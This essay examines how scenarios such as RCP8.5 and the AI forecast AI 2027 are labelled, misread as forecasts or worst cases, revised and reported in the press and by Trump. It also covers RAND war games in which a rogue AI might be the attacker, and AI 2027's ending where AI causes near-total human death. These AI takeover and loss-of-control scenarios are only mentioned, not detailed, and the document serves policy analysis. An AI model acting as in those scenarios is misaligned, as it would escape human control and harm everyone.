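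The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack, and many of the responses were incompatible. If China had attacked, they favoured moving forces to deter it around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They therefore valued being able to identify an attacker fast, a finding that is less surprising given that the designers had withheld the attacker's identity. The players also found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The government can decide on these measures without estimating how likely an AI is to be the attacker, although it still has to judge whether the protection is worth the cost.

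Smith and colleagues admit that it is unclear how people might lose control of an AI. They chose the case because the harm could be very large, and they also regard advanced AI as technically credible. Requiring both is about the right standard for a stress test, because the size of the harm alone could be used to justify preparing for anything.

Players can learn from a game that timing matters, but not how much time there is. In another RAND exercise, based on a scenario called "Two Moonshots", players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Those who believed that the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

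Several other groups run similar exercises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes strategies that players often adopted in 43 games of "Intelligence Rising", played over four years. It relies on the facilitators' experience, which is a good source of ideas but weaker evidence than a record designed in advance to test them. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing a simulated AI crisis.

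The AI Futures Project also tests policies by writing scenarios about them. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), it recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better, and argues that many proposals fail this test. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the writer can choose helpful circumstances. A policy that works in one favourable story may fail in most others, so a government would want to test it in severe ones too.

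### Calling AI 2027 a worst case

AI 2027 has been a convenient starting point for these exercises, but its authors had called it their best guess, and the AI Futures Project described it in October 2025 as "a descriptive forecast". It is easily mistaken for a worst case because almost everyone dies in one of its endings. Steven Novella's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) calls it "a sci-fi worst-case scenario" and summarises only that ending. Novella, a neurologist who blogs about science, thinks the story unlikely as a whole but finds its basic elements individually plausible.

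Novella's description is understandable, because "worst case" can refer to the outcome or to the assumptions, and the outcome of the race ending could hardly be worse. But Kokotajlo and colleagues did not choose the most unfavourable assumption at each step, as someone designing a severe test might. They thought AI progress in 2027 could plausibly reach five times the pace in the story.

An official who treats AI 2027 as the worst case could stop stress-testing a plan too soon. Suppose a government would need six months to pass emergency laws once AI began doing most AI research. In AI 2027, the step from there to superhuman ability at everything takes about a year, so the government would have time. At five times that speed, the step would take about ten weeks, and the laws would come too late.

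Mistaking AI 2027 for a worst case also affects estimates of expected harm. People usually assume that a worst case is very unlikely, so they may give the scenario almost no weight. Scott Alexander's estimate implied roughly a 20% chance of progress at least as fast as the scenario describes. The chance of the catastrophe is a separate matter. A reader may well disagree with the 20% figure, but should do so because of the evidence and not because of a label AI 2027 never used.

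People who mistake a worst case for a best guess give a severe scenario too much weight. Treating RCP8.5 as a best guess has exaggerated the benefits of climate policies, and it could lead a town to build a dyke it will never need. They also judge the scenario by the wrong standard afterwards. In the RAND scenario by Smith and colleagues, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles in late 2025 or early 2026. No such attack happened, but it would be unfair to call them bad forecasters for that, because they were describing a worst case. AI 2027 is a forecast, so its misses should count against it. Calling it a worst case would excuse those misses and also discount whatever it got right.

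## How politicians and the press read the scenarios and their revision

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecasters behind AI 2027 had delayed their predicted date for superhuman AI. In May Donald Trump announced that the climate projections made with RCP8.5 had been wrong. In both cases researchers had revised their work, and other people concluded that the earlier version had failed. Whether it had failed depends on what kind of claim it was.

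### When a scenario can be wrong

The claims people make with scenarios can fail in different ways. The examples here are simplified:

| Claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One thing would follow from another | If emissions follow RCP8.5, the world will warm by more than 4 °C | Emissions follow the path and the warming is very different |
| The condition is likely | The world is heading for RCP8.5 | Evidence about coal, technology and policy |
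| An event will happen by a date | A superhuman coder will exist by March 2027 | The date passes without one |
| An event has a certain probability | There is a 20% chance of one by then | A poor record over many such forecasts |

The first claim is a projection, so it remains untested if emissions are lower, though better climate science could still prove it wrong. The second claim can be wrong even if the first is correct.

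Forecasters often score a probability with the formula

score = (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Suppose one person gave human-level AI by the end of 2027 a 20% chance and another gave it 90%. If it does not arrive, they score 0.04 and 0.81. If it does, they score 0.64 and 0.01. Someone who says in 2028 that both were wrong about 2027 is ignoring a large difference between them, although a single event is not much evidence about either forecaster.

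A revision is weaker evidence than a failed test. Researchers may revise a scenario because the world has changed or because they have noticed an avoidable mistake.

### The executive order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that lists the use of RCP8.5 among its examples of federal agencies using science "in a highly misleading manner". The order calls the pathway a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions, such as burning more coal than is estimated to be recoverable, and says scientists have warned against presenting it as a likely outcome.

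Hausfather and Peters had given this warning in *Nature* five years earlier. But the order criticizes the agencies for using RCP8.5 to assess a "higher" warming scenario, not for ignoring the warning. "Higher" is a fair name for the highest of four pathways and doesn't imply that it is likely. A better criticism would have been that readers could mistake the difference in damage between two pathways for the benefit of climate policy.

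The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), left out the words "as a likely outcome", so it said that scientists had criticised the scenario itself as misleading. That criticism would cast doubt even on studies that don't depend on the scenario being likely.

For scenarios in general, the order also requires federal employees to be "transparent about the likelihood of the assumptions and scenarios used". They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where the scenarios are otherwise relevant to the agency's work.

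The requirement to be open about likelihood seems sensible and is close to what Stephen Schneider wanted from the IPCC in 2001. It is hard to apply to climate scenarios, because their designers publish no probabilities and outside estimates differ considerably. The restriction on unlikely scenarios still allows stress tests, since a very severe flood is clearly pertinent to the design of a dam. However, the order does not define "highly unlikely" or "overly precautionary", and it puts a senior presidential appointee in each agency in charge of handling alleged violations. An appointee who disliked the results of a stress test could probably use the rule against it.

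The order also gives a better example of the problem than RCP8.5. According to the White House, the National Marine Fisheries Service based an official opinion on a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale, even though it believed the projection was "very likely" wrong. An appeals court overturned the opinion. If that account is right, the agency used a worst case where it should have used its best estimate.

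The campaign against RCP8.5 began before Trump's second term. Project 2025, a policy programme published by the conservative Heritage Foundation in 2023, called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios", including those based on RCP8.5, from the new government's first day. *Trump’s false claims about the IPCC and ‘RCP8.5’ climate scenario*, a factcheck by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) for the website Carbon Brief, describes this history.

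### Trump's post of May 2026

On 16 May 2026, about a month after Van Vuuren and colleagues published the new climate scenarios, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its own projections, RCP8.5, were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He began with "GOOD RIDDANCE!" and accused Democrats of using climate change to frighten Americans for 15 years.

Trump was presumably referring to the IPCC, which did not produce RCP8.5 or its replacements. Climate modellers organise that work through the World Climate Research Programme, and the IPCC assesses the results. Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that his team had treated the IPCC's comments on the new scenarios the same way as anyone else's. The research programme is also a UN body, so Trump was partly right to mention the United Nations, but wrong about which part of it was responsible.

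Many others wrongly credited the IPCC with the revision, including the *New York Post* and the *Daily Caller*. Media Matters, a progressive campaign group, made the same mistake in the headline of an article criticising their coverage, *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*.

Nobody had admitted that the projections were wrong, either. Van Vuuren and colleagues had concluded that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". That is a judgement about the emissions, not about how much the world would warm if they occurred.

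By Trump's standard, most scenarios would also be wrong, however good the science was. The four RCPs describe four different futures, so at least three of them could not happen. The new set also drops the lowest-emissions pathways, and warming in its lowest scenario peaks at about 1.7 °C, as Chris Smith, one of the designers, told McSweeney and colleagues. Anyone who takes the removal of RCP8.5 as proof that climate scientists were too pessimistic should also take this change as proof that they were too optimistic.

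The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some people on the right, including Trump, were taking the revision as a sign that global warming is not a significant threat. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, called climate change "basically a non-issue". Neither conclusion follows from the revision. Van Vuuren said the world was on course for 2.5 to 3 °C of warming. Removing an unlikely extreme lowers the expected harm somewhat, but most of the expected harm comes from less extreme, more likely outcomes.

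But Trump's post came close to a sound complaint. Some researchers and journalists had mistakenly told the public that RCP8.5 was where the world was likely to head without new climate policies. Van Vuuren, the lead designer of the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was "incorrect" to call the pathway business as usual, and that it had "never been a likely outcome".

Van Vuuren also said that RCP8.5 was always meant as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario", but the designers did not publish that judgement in 2011. If they had, readers would have had much less excuse for their mistake.

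McSweeney and colleagues distinguish carefully between scenarios and forecasts, and correctly identify who produced the pathways. They are a little lenient about the label, which they attribute to "some research papers" although journalists used it too. Hausfather, one of the three, had been arguing against the label since 2019, so their leniency was probably due to limited space and not an attempt to protect climate scientists.

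News reports blurred the difference between a scenario and a forecast. *The Australian* wrote that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts", but RCP8.5 was not a forecast, and the scientists had put their proposal through a public review. The *Washington Post*, in a passage that Media Matters quotes approvingly, described the old scenario as one in which countries "continue to burn oil, gas and coal unabated". This description leaves out the enormous growth in coal use that RCP8.5 assumed, so a reader would think the scenario was business as usual.

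The Associated Press (2026) published its own factcheck of the post. It said the UN's climate reports cover what is "likely to happen", then explained that scientists base their projections on "a buffet of potential scenarios". Both descriptions can be defended, but someone reading quickly could easily conclude that all the scenarios are likely.

Hausfather told the *Washington Post* that today's scenarios differ from those of 15 years ago "because the world is different". This explains well why scientists revise scenarios in general, but only partly explains the revision of RCP8.5, whose coal assumptions were doubtful from the start.

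### AI 2027 in the press and in Washington

Readers of RCP8.5 mistook a conditional scenario for a forecast. AI 2027 was a forecast, but an uncertain one, and the usual mistake was to read it as confident.

About six weeks after AI 2027 came out, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo. The newspaper published the interview, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The question mark is a slight hedge, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought that Kokotajlo expected AI to take over in 2027. His median for AGI at the time was 2028.

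Six days later Douthat released an interview with Vice President JD Vance, recorded in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. The summary of *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025) lists immigration, trade and AI's potential effects on society among the interview's subjects. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

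Officials could have paid this attention without expecting superhuman AI in 2027, since somebody who gave it a 10% chance would have good reason to invite the forecaster to testify. The attention does make press reports of his views more important, because a senator is more likely to have seen a headline than a table of medians.

### The reports of a delay

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model of AI progress, which gave later dates than the model it had released with AI 2027. The *Guardian* reported this in January under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* referred to a "doom timeline" and said that a model predicting superintelligence "has been delayed". The forecasters had changed an estimate, and calling that a delay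 makes the original date sound like a schedule.

The AI Futures Project replied on 27 January that these and several other articles contained substantial errors. It objected that:

- The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the authors were confident about 2027.
- The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the authors' old most likely year with a new figure of a different kind, the date the new model gave when every input was set to its median. The *Washington Post* had also compared the old year with Kokotajlo's new medians.
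- The same four papers had implied that the model's default results were Kokotajlo's view, when they used Lifland's inputs.

Comparing a median with the old mode is the most important of these errors. A single forecast can have a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030, so a reporter who subtracts one from the other may find a three-year delay even though the forecast hasn't changed.

The date a model gives with median inputs may not be the median date either. Suppose a project needs two parts, built independently and at the same time, and each is equally likely to take one, three or five years. The median for each part is three years, so a model with median inputs gives three years for the project. But the project is finished only when both parts are, and the chance that both take three years or less is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%. The median for the whole project is therefore five years. In other models,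 median inputs can give a date later than the median, or very close to it.

The authors had also made these mistakes easy to make. They had not given much prominence to their old medians or their new most likely year, and the new model's website opened with Lifland's inputs, although the page explained this. The authors wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

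Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI still moved substantially on a fair comparison, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, or about two and a half years. In November he had said that events seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The newspapers were right that his forecast had moved later, but readers of their reports could easily misjudge how far it had moved and how confident he had originally been.

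Capacity, a trade publication, noted that AI 2027 had acknowledged uncertainty, but still called 2027 "a central estimate". It also reported that autonomous coding was now expected towards the early 2030s. That was Lifland's view, but Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

Some commentators thought the date mattered little. On his blog The NESS (2026), Steven Novella called the timeline "a small criticism" of the scenario and invited readers to add 20 years to it and see if they felt much better. He has a point that a later date would not make the danger less real. But he also admits that the amount of time matters, because people need it to look for solutions. Another 20 years would also change what a government ought to do first.

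### How the forecasts moved

Reports about these forecasts often mix up AGI and automated coding. The AI Futures Project now defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An "automated coder" is a less demanding milestone. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. (The superhuman coder in AI 2027 is similar but somewhat more capable.) The medians since AI 2027 are:

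| | Kokotajlo, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, AGI | Lifland, automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | | 2033 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | | 2035 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Late 2029 | January 2035 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2030 |

The April 2026 figures for AGI come from subtracting the roughly 1.5 years by which both forecasters said their medians had moved.

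These changes are small compared with Kokotajlo's earlier ones. According to the project's reconstruction, his median forecast for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 he saw about a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030, though that is not exactly the same milestone as AGI.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains April's move to earlier dates. Much of the explanation rests on work by METR, which tests AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long this horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's model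 Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simplified calculation shows how much such changes can matter. Suppose that the horizon is now one hour, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. Then

months needed = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

A three-year requirement is 6,000 hours, or about 12.6 doublings, which takes 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year leaves 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. In this example, most of the change comes from the faster doubling. The project's real model was more complicated, partly because it allowed AI to speed up AI research. It was similarly sensitive to inputs that nobody can measure precisely.

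Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved later in each of his updates between April 2025 and January 2026, and then moved earlier. A run of revisions in one direction is evidence that a forecaster is adjusting too slowly, because anyone who can predict their own next revision should have made it already. The evidence is only mild, since several pieces of news can happen to point the same way.

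### The authors grade themselves

AI 2027 contained enough numbers for its authors to check it against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in February that progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They added a note that a preliminary analysis of data up to July put the figure at about 75%.

The 65% figure describes the pace of events relative to AI 2027, not the share of its predictions that came true. For each measure, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story, where 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast, and then averaged the results. At 65% of the pace, something that AI 2027 predicts for a year after publication would happen after about 18 months, and a critic who marked each dated prediction right or wrong would mark it wrong.

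Some of the results were:

| | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best score on the coding test rose 2.5 points from 72%, instead of the 13 in the scenario. Revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest single training run.

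The overall figure depends on the averaging method. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the less flattering one, which groups related predictions first and gave averages between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

How accurate the forecast looks also depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's coding time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected trajectory from the project's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. The corrected trajectory better reflects what the model implied, but a strict judge would hold the authors to the curve that readers saw in April 2025.

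Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and they made the most judgement calls on predictions without numbers. They considered most of these qualitative predictions to be on pace. In the scenario, for instance, coding AIs take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They doubted that this was especially common, but thought the "spirit" of the prediction was correct because people were using the agents more autonomously. That reading is reasonable, though a hostile grader could have marked the prediction down. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of all the quantitative predictions and results, so other people can check at least that part.

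By August the estimate had risen again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put real-world progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Some of the rise may come from a change in method, since they dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where SWE-bench results had fallen well short. Dropping them makes sense for measuring the current pace, but an assessment of how accurate AI 2027 was should include them.

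The AI Futures Project also listed some clear misses. In the scenario, the Chinese government recognizes the importance of AI in mid-2026 and starts to combine the country's AI projects. The authors thought they would probably have heard by then if this had happened. Leading American companies had not reached the level of security the scenario described, and a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI had hardly changed, which the authors called their biggest predictive error. AI 2027 was more accurate about the gap between the two countries. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind, and the authors cited an estimate of about seven.

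The pace can be turned into a date, as the authors do:

date = April 2025 + (months after publication in the story ÷ pace)

AI progress in the scenario accelerates sharply during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, that would take 32 to 51 months, which gives a range of late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. The calculation assumes that a pace measured on test scores and revenue also applies to very different events, such as AI taking over AI research. The 2025 results don't test that assumption, and the most important predictions in AI 2027 are for dates still to come.

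### The forecasts of August and November 2026

In the August update, the forecasters considered two new ways to predict an automated coder, in addition to time horizons. One extends the growth in AI companies' revenue. The other extends "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. A simple extrapolation gives

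5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

or about May 2028. The present value is hard to establish. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had put theirs at about 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

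All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement probably deserves less weight than agreement among three independent studies would, since the same few people chose the inputs. The authors acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

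They also clarified what they were forecasting. Until then, some of them had tried to predict when AI would actually reach each milestone, and others had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow it down. From August onwards, all their forecasts assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible. This makes the forecasts easier to interpret but also conditional, so a reader who wants to know what will actually happen also has to estimate how likely a slowdown is.

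The dates then moved much closer. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed progress. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestone differs from both AGI and an automated coder, so its dates do not belong in the same series as the medians above. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

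The reason was a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if this is right, AI is speeding up progress by an amount that the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 1.2 times, and the case that progress is ahead of the scenario would be much weaker.

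The post's full title ends with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "Looks Like" is a hedge, but the title omits the condition that nobody slows AI down. The authors had complained in January about headlines that made them seem too sure of 2027, but a journalist could reasonably defend repeating this title.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the evidence pointed to earlier dates, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline instead of a possibility. He also thought that many forecasters who had just changed their minds should have done so months earlier, based on what the AI companies had already said about their progress.

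If AI development continues at full speed, people can check the November forecast at the end of 2027. If governments or companies slow development first and no superhuman AI researcher exists by then, that won't show that the forecasters were wrong, just as low emissions don't refute a projection made with RCP8.5. But the original AI 2027 did not make this exception for its race ending.

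## How to frame, label and cite a scenario

RCP8.5's creators wrote that they attached no likelihood to it, and *AI 2027* stated in its first footnote that its authors' median forecasts were later than the dates in the story. Both statements were accurate, but many people who quoted the two works left them out. A good label has to stay attached when someone copies a single sentence or number, because most people come across a scenario through such excerpts.

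### Neutral names

Van Vuuren and colleagues named the seven new climate scenarios after what happens to emissions in each. The temperatures below are Hausfather's estimates from a simple climate model. "Net zero" means people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit.

| Name | Emissions | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, after governments roll back climate policies | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
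| High-to-Low | Similar to High until mid-century, then down to net zero by 2100 | 2.8 °C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies in force in 2025 continue | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Similar to Medium until 2040, then down to net zero by 2100 | 2.3 °C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Fall fast enough that warming probably stays below 2 °C | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Fall more slowly at first, followed by very large removals of carbon dioxide | 1.7 °C (1.2–2.5) |
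| Very Low | Fall as fast as plausible | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |

The name RCP8.5 doesn't suggest that the pathway is likely, but it meant nothing to outsiders, so writers paraphrased it, often as "business as usual". Calling the pathway "high" would probably have prevented some of the confusion, because readers understand the word and can tell from it that there are lower scenarios.

The new names have their own problems. "Medium" sounds like the most likely future, and Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that it isn't. "High-to-Low" sounds much safer than "Medium", but the two lead to almost the same warming in 2100 because most of the emissions cuts in High-to-Low come late. The names are also relative to the other scenarios in the same round of climate modelling. Hausfather calculates that the highest scenarios in the three previous rounds led to 4.6 to 4.9 °C of warming, compared with 3.3 °C for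 High. A reader comparing an old "high-emissions" study with a new one could easily conclude that scientists now expect the climate to respond less strongly. Adding the year, as in "High (2026)", would help.

AI 2027, by contrast, has a date in its title. The names of its two endings, "race" and "slowdown", are closer to ScenarioMIP's because they describe what people do. A title like those would have kept 2027 out of many headlines. It might also have attracted fewer readers, though nobody knows how many people read the scenario because of its title. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, say that millions of people read AI 2027, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance was one of them.

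### Writing out the assumption

In their *Nature* comment *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) called for more realistic baselines. The simplest way to follow this advice is to state what a scenario assumes instead of labelling it "business as usual", which has at least three meanings.

ScenarioMIP's Medium scenario shows how much an assumption has to specify. It includes only policies that governments have officially put in place, so it leaves out pledges and net-zero targets that no policy supports yet. The modellers assume that policies with an end date continue past it. They hold climate policy constant but let technology and other kinds of policy change. Most of this fits in one short sentence: "Policies in force in 2025 continue, and governments add no new ones."

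Writing "policies in force in 2025" instead of "current policies" keeps the label correct in 2028 and later, when the IPCC and governments will still be using these scenarios.

Stating the scenario's assumptions in the same sentence as its result would also have prevented much of the misuse of RCP8.5. "With no climate policy and a very large expansion of coal, the world would warm by more than 4 °C" is hard to mistake for a prediction. The sentence is longer, which is a problem for a chart label but hardly for a report. ScenarioMIP has also dropped scenarios with no climate policy. This removes a common source of confusion, but researchers who want to know what existing policies have achieved will have to find a no-policy baseline elsewhere.

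AI forecasters have their own versions of "business as usual", such as "if AI progress continues unchecked". The AI 2027 team now writes "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", in a passage that thezvi quotes. This wording is clearer, though people could still argue about whether a three-month pause at one company is substantial.

### Giving a probability, or saying there is none

People disagree about whether scenarios should be given probabilities, but saying whether a scenario has one takes almost no effort. ScenarioMIP's designers say that their seven scenarios have none, so a user who treats them as equally likely can't attribute that assumption to the designers.

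RCP8.5's creators said they assigned it no likelihood, but few people who download emissions data or copy a chart will also read the paper that describes the scenarios. Scenario designers would do better to put "no probability assigned" in the data file and the chart caption as well.

When a scenario gives specific dates, readers also need the median forecast and a range. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, gives his in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which he wrote after someone misinterpreted his views. He puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These figures show that he takes 2027 seriously but thinks AGI will probably take longer, and that he is very unsure, since the middle half of his forecast covers 18 years.

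A line like this under the title of AI 2027, with each author's figures, would have been much more informative than the "somewhat longer" of the November 2025 notice. It would also have given reporters the right number to compare with later medians. The drawback is that readers would immediately ask why the story is dated 2027 if its authors expect the events later, though this is a fair question and the authors had an answer to it.

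The milestone needs a definition too. Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project defines it differently, so his forecast of 2034 and Kokotajlo's median are forecasts of different events.

### Experiments on wording

The IPCC gives its likelihood terms fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what probabilities sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. The volunteers' answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they could look those meanings up.

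In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. People took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers put the numerical range beside each term, their interpretations moved closer to the official meanings.

If readers treat descriptions of scenarios in the same way, many who see RCP8.5 called "very unlikely" will think it more likely than the writer meant. Adding the number, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", should work better. Van Vuuren and colleagues do this once, saying that the Low scenario should be "likely (>66 % probability)" to stay below 2 °C. They give no figure for "plausible", although their whole set of scenarios depends on it.

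Replacing "prediction" with "projection" is less likely to help much. *"Prediction" or "Projection"?* (Bray and von Storch, 2009) reports a survey of climate scientists in which about 29% of respondents associated projections with *probable* developments, although the IPCC's use of the term does not imply that they are probable. If that many specialists don't observe the distinction, newspaper readers are unlikely to notice it. But the survey covered only experts, so it does not show how the choice of word affects the public. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people the same paragraph with "prediction", with "projection", or with the condition written out, and then asking how likely they think the outcome is. My guess is that writing out the condition would have the largest effect.

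Disclaimers on stories may also do less than authors hope. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) reports four experiments on how stories change beliefs. The more absorbed people were in a story, the more their beliefs agreed with it, and labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. A notice on AI 2027 could therefore correct what readers say about its date without changing how likely the events feel to them.

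None of these studies tested the name of a climate pathway or a dated story about AI, and telling readers "this is fiction" is different from telling them "our median is later". The IPCC experiments are good evidence for putting numbers beside words. The evidence for the other practices comes mostly from what happened to particular scenarios, where many things changed at once.

### Publishing contrasting scenarios together

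A single story can look like the only possible future. ScenarioMIP avoids this by publishing seven scenarios. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to AI for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. *Advanced AI* presents five scenarios, including one in which AI's capabilities plateau.

RCP8.5 was part of a set, but people still quoted it alone. The two endings of AI 2027 share the same story until well into 2027, so they show uncertainty about the outcome but not about the date. A contrasting scenario helps most if it differs on the point that readers are likely to get wrong. For AI 2027, this would have been a version in which the same events happen in the 2030s.

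A second full-length version of AI 2027 might have taken nearly as long to write as the first. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried a quicker approach and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios by other people. A contest can produce a wider range of views than one team would, but the alternatives appear later and elsewhere, and many readers of the original will never see them. A one-page outline of a slower future on the same website would have been a reasonable compromise.

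### Dating, updating and retiring

Scenarios go out of date while people are still using them. SSP5-8.5 and its companion scenarios used historical data that ended in 2015, and climate modellers did not finish running them until 2020. The new set matches observed emissions up to 2023, and its scenarios start to diverge in 2026. These later dates delay the problem. Printing the date of the last real data beside each result would show readers how old a scenario is.

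The AI Futures Project intends to update its forecasts regularly. Lifland and colleagues say that their update for the second quarter of 2026 came out only in August, partly because the team had been busy finishing another scenario. Updates take time from other work, and they can also reduce authors' credibility. In Twyman's piece in *The Good News*, a reader who had found AI 2027 terrifying describes the project as "backpedaling" and says that it revised its forecast "quietly", although the project had published its revisions on its blog and website. A dated list of changes on the original scenario's page would make this accusation harder to sustain, because readers of the old forecast would see the new one.

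Retiring a scenario calls for careful wording. Van Vuuren and colleagues gave reasons for dropping emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5, which was good practice, but many people took the decision to mean that the climate projections had been wrong. A short notice could have stated what remained valid:

> We no longer consider these emissions plausible. Studies of how the climate would respond to them are still valid for that question, but this scenario is not a suitable baseline for estimating a policy's benefits.

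Retiring a scenario also makes old and new results harder to compare. ScenarioMIP's designers chose not to match the previous round's forcing levels because they think other standard experiments are better for comparing generations of climate models. Climate modellers lose little, but a city that based its flood plan on SSP5-8.5 will need help relating that plan to the new scenarios.

### AI 2040 as a test of labelling

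In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Four of its six authors had worked on AI 2027. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

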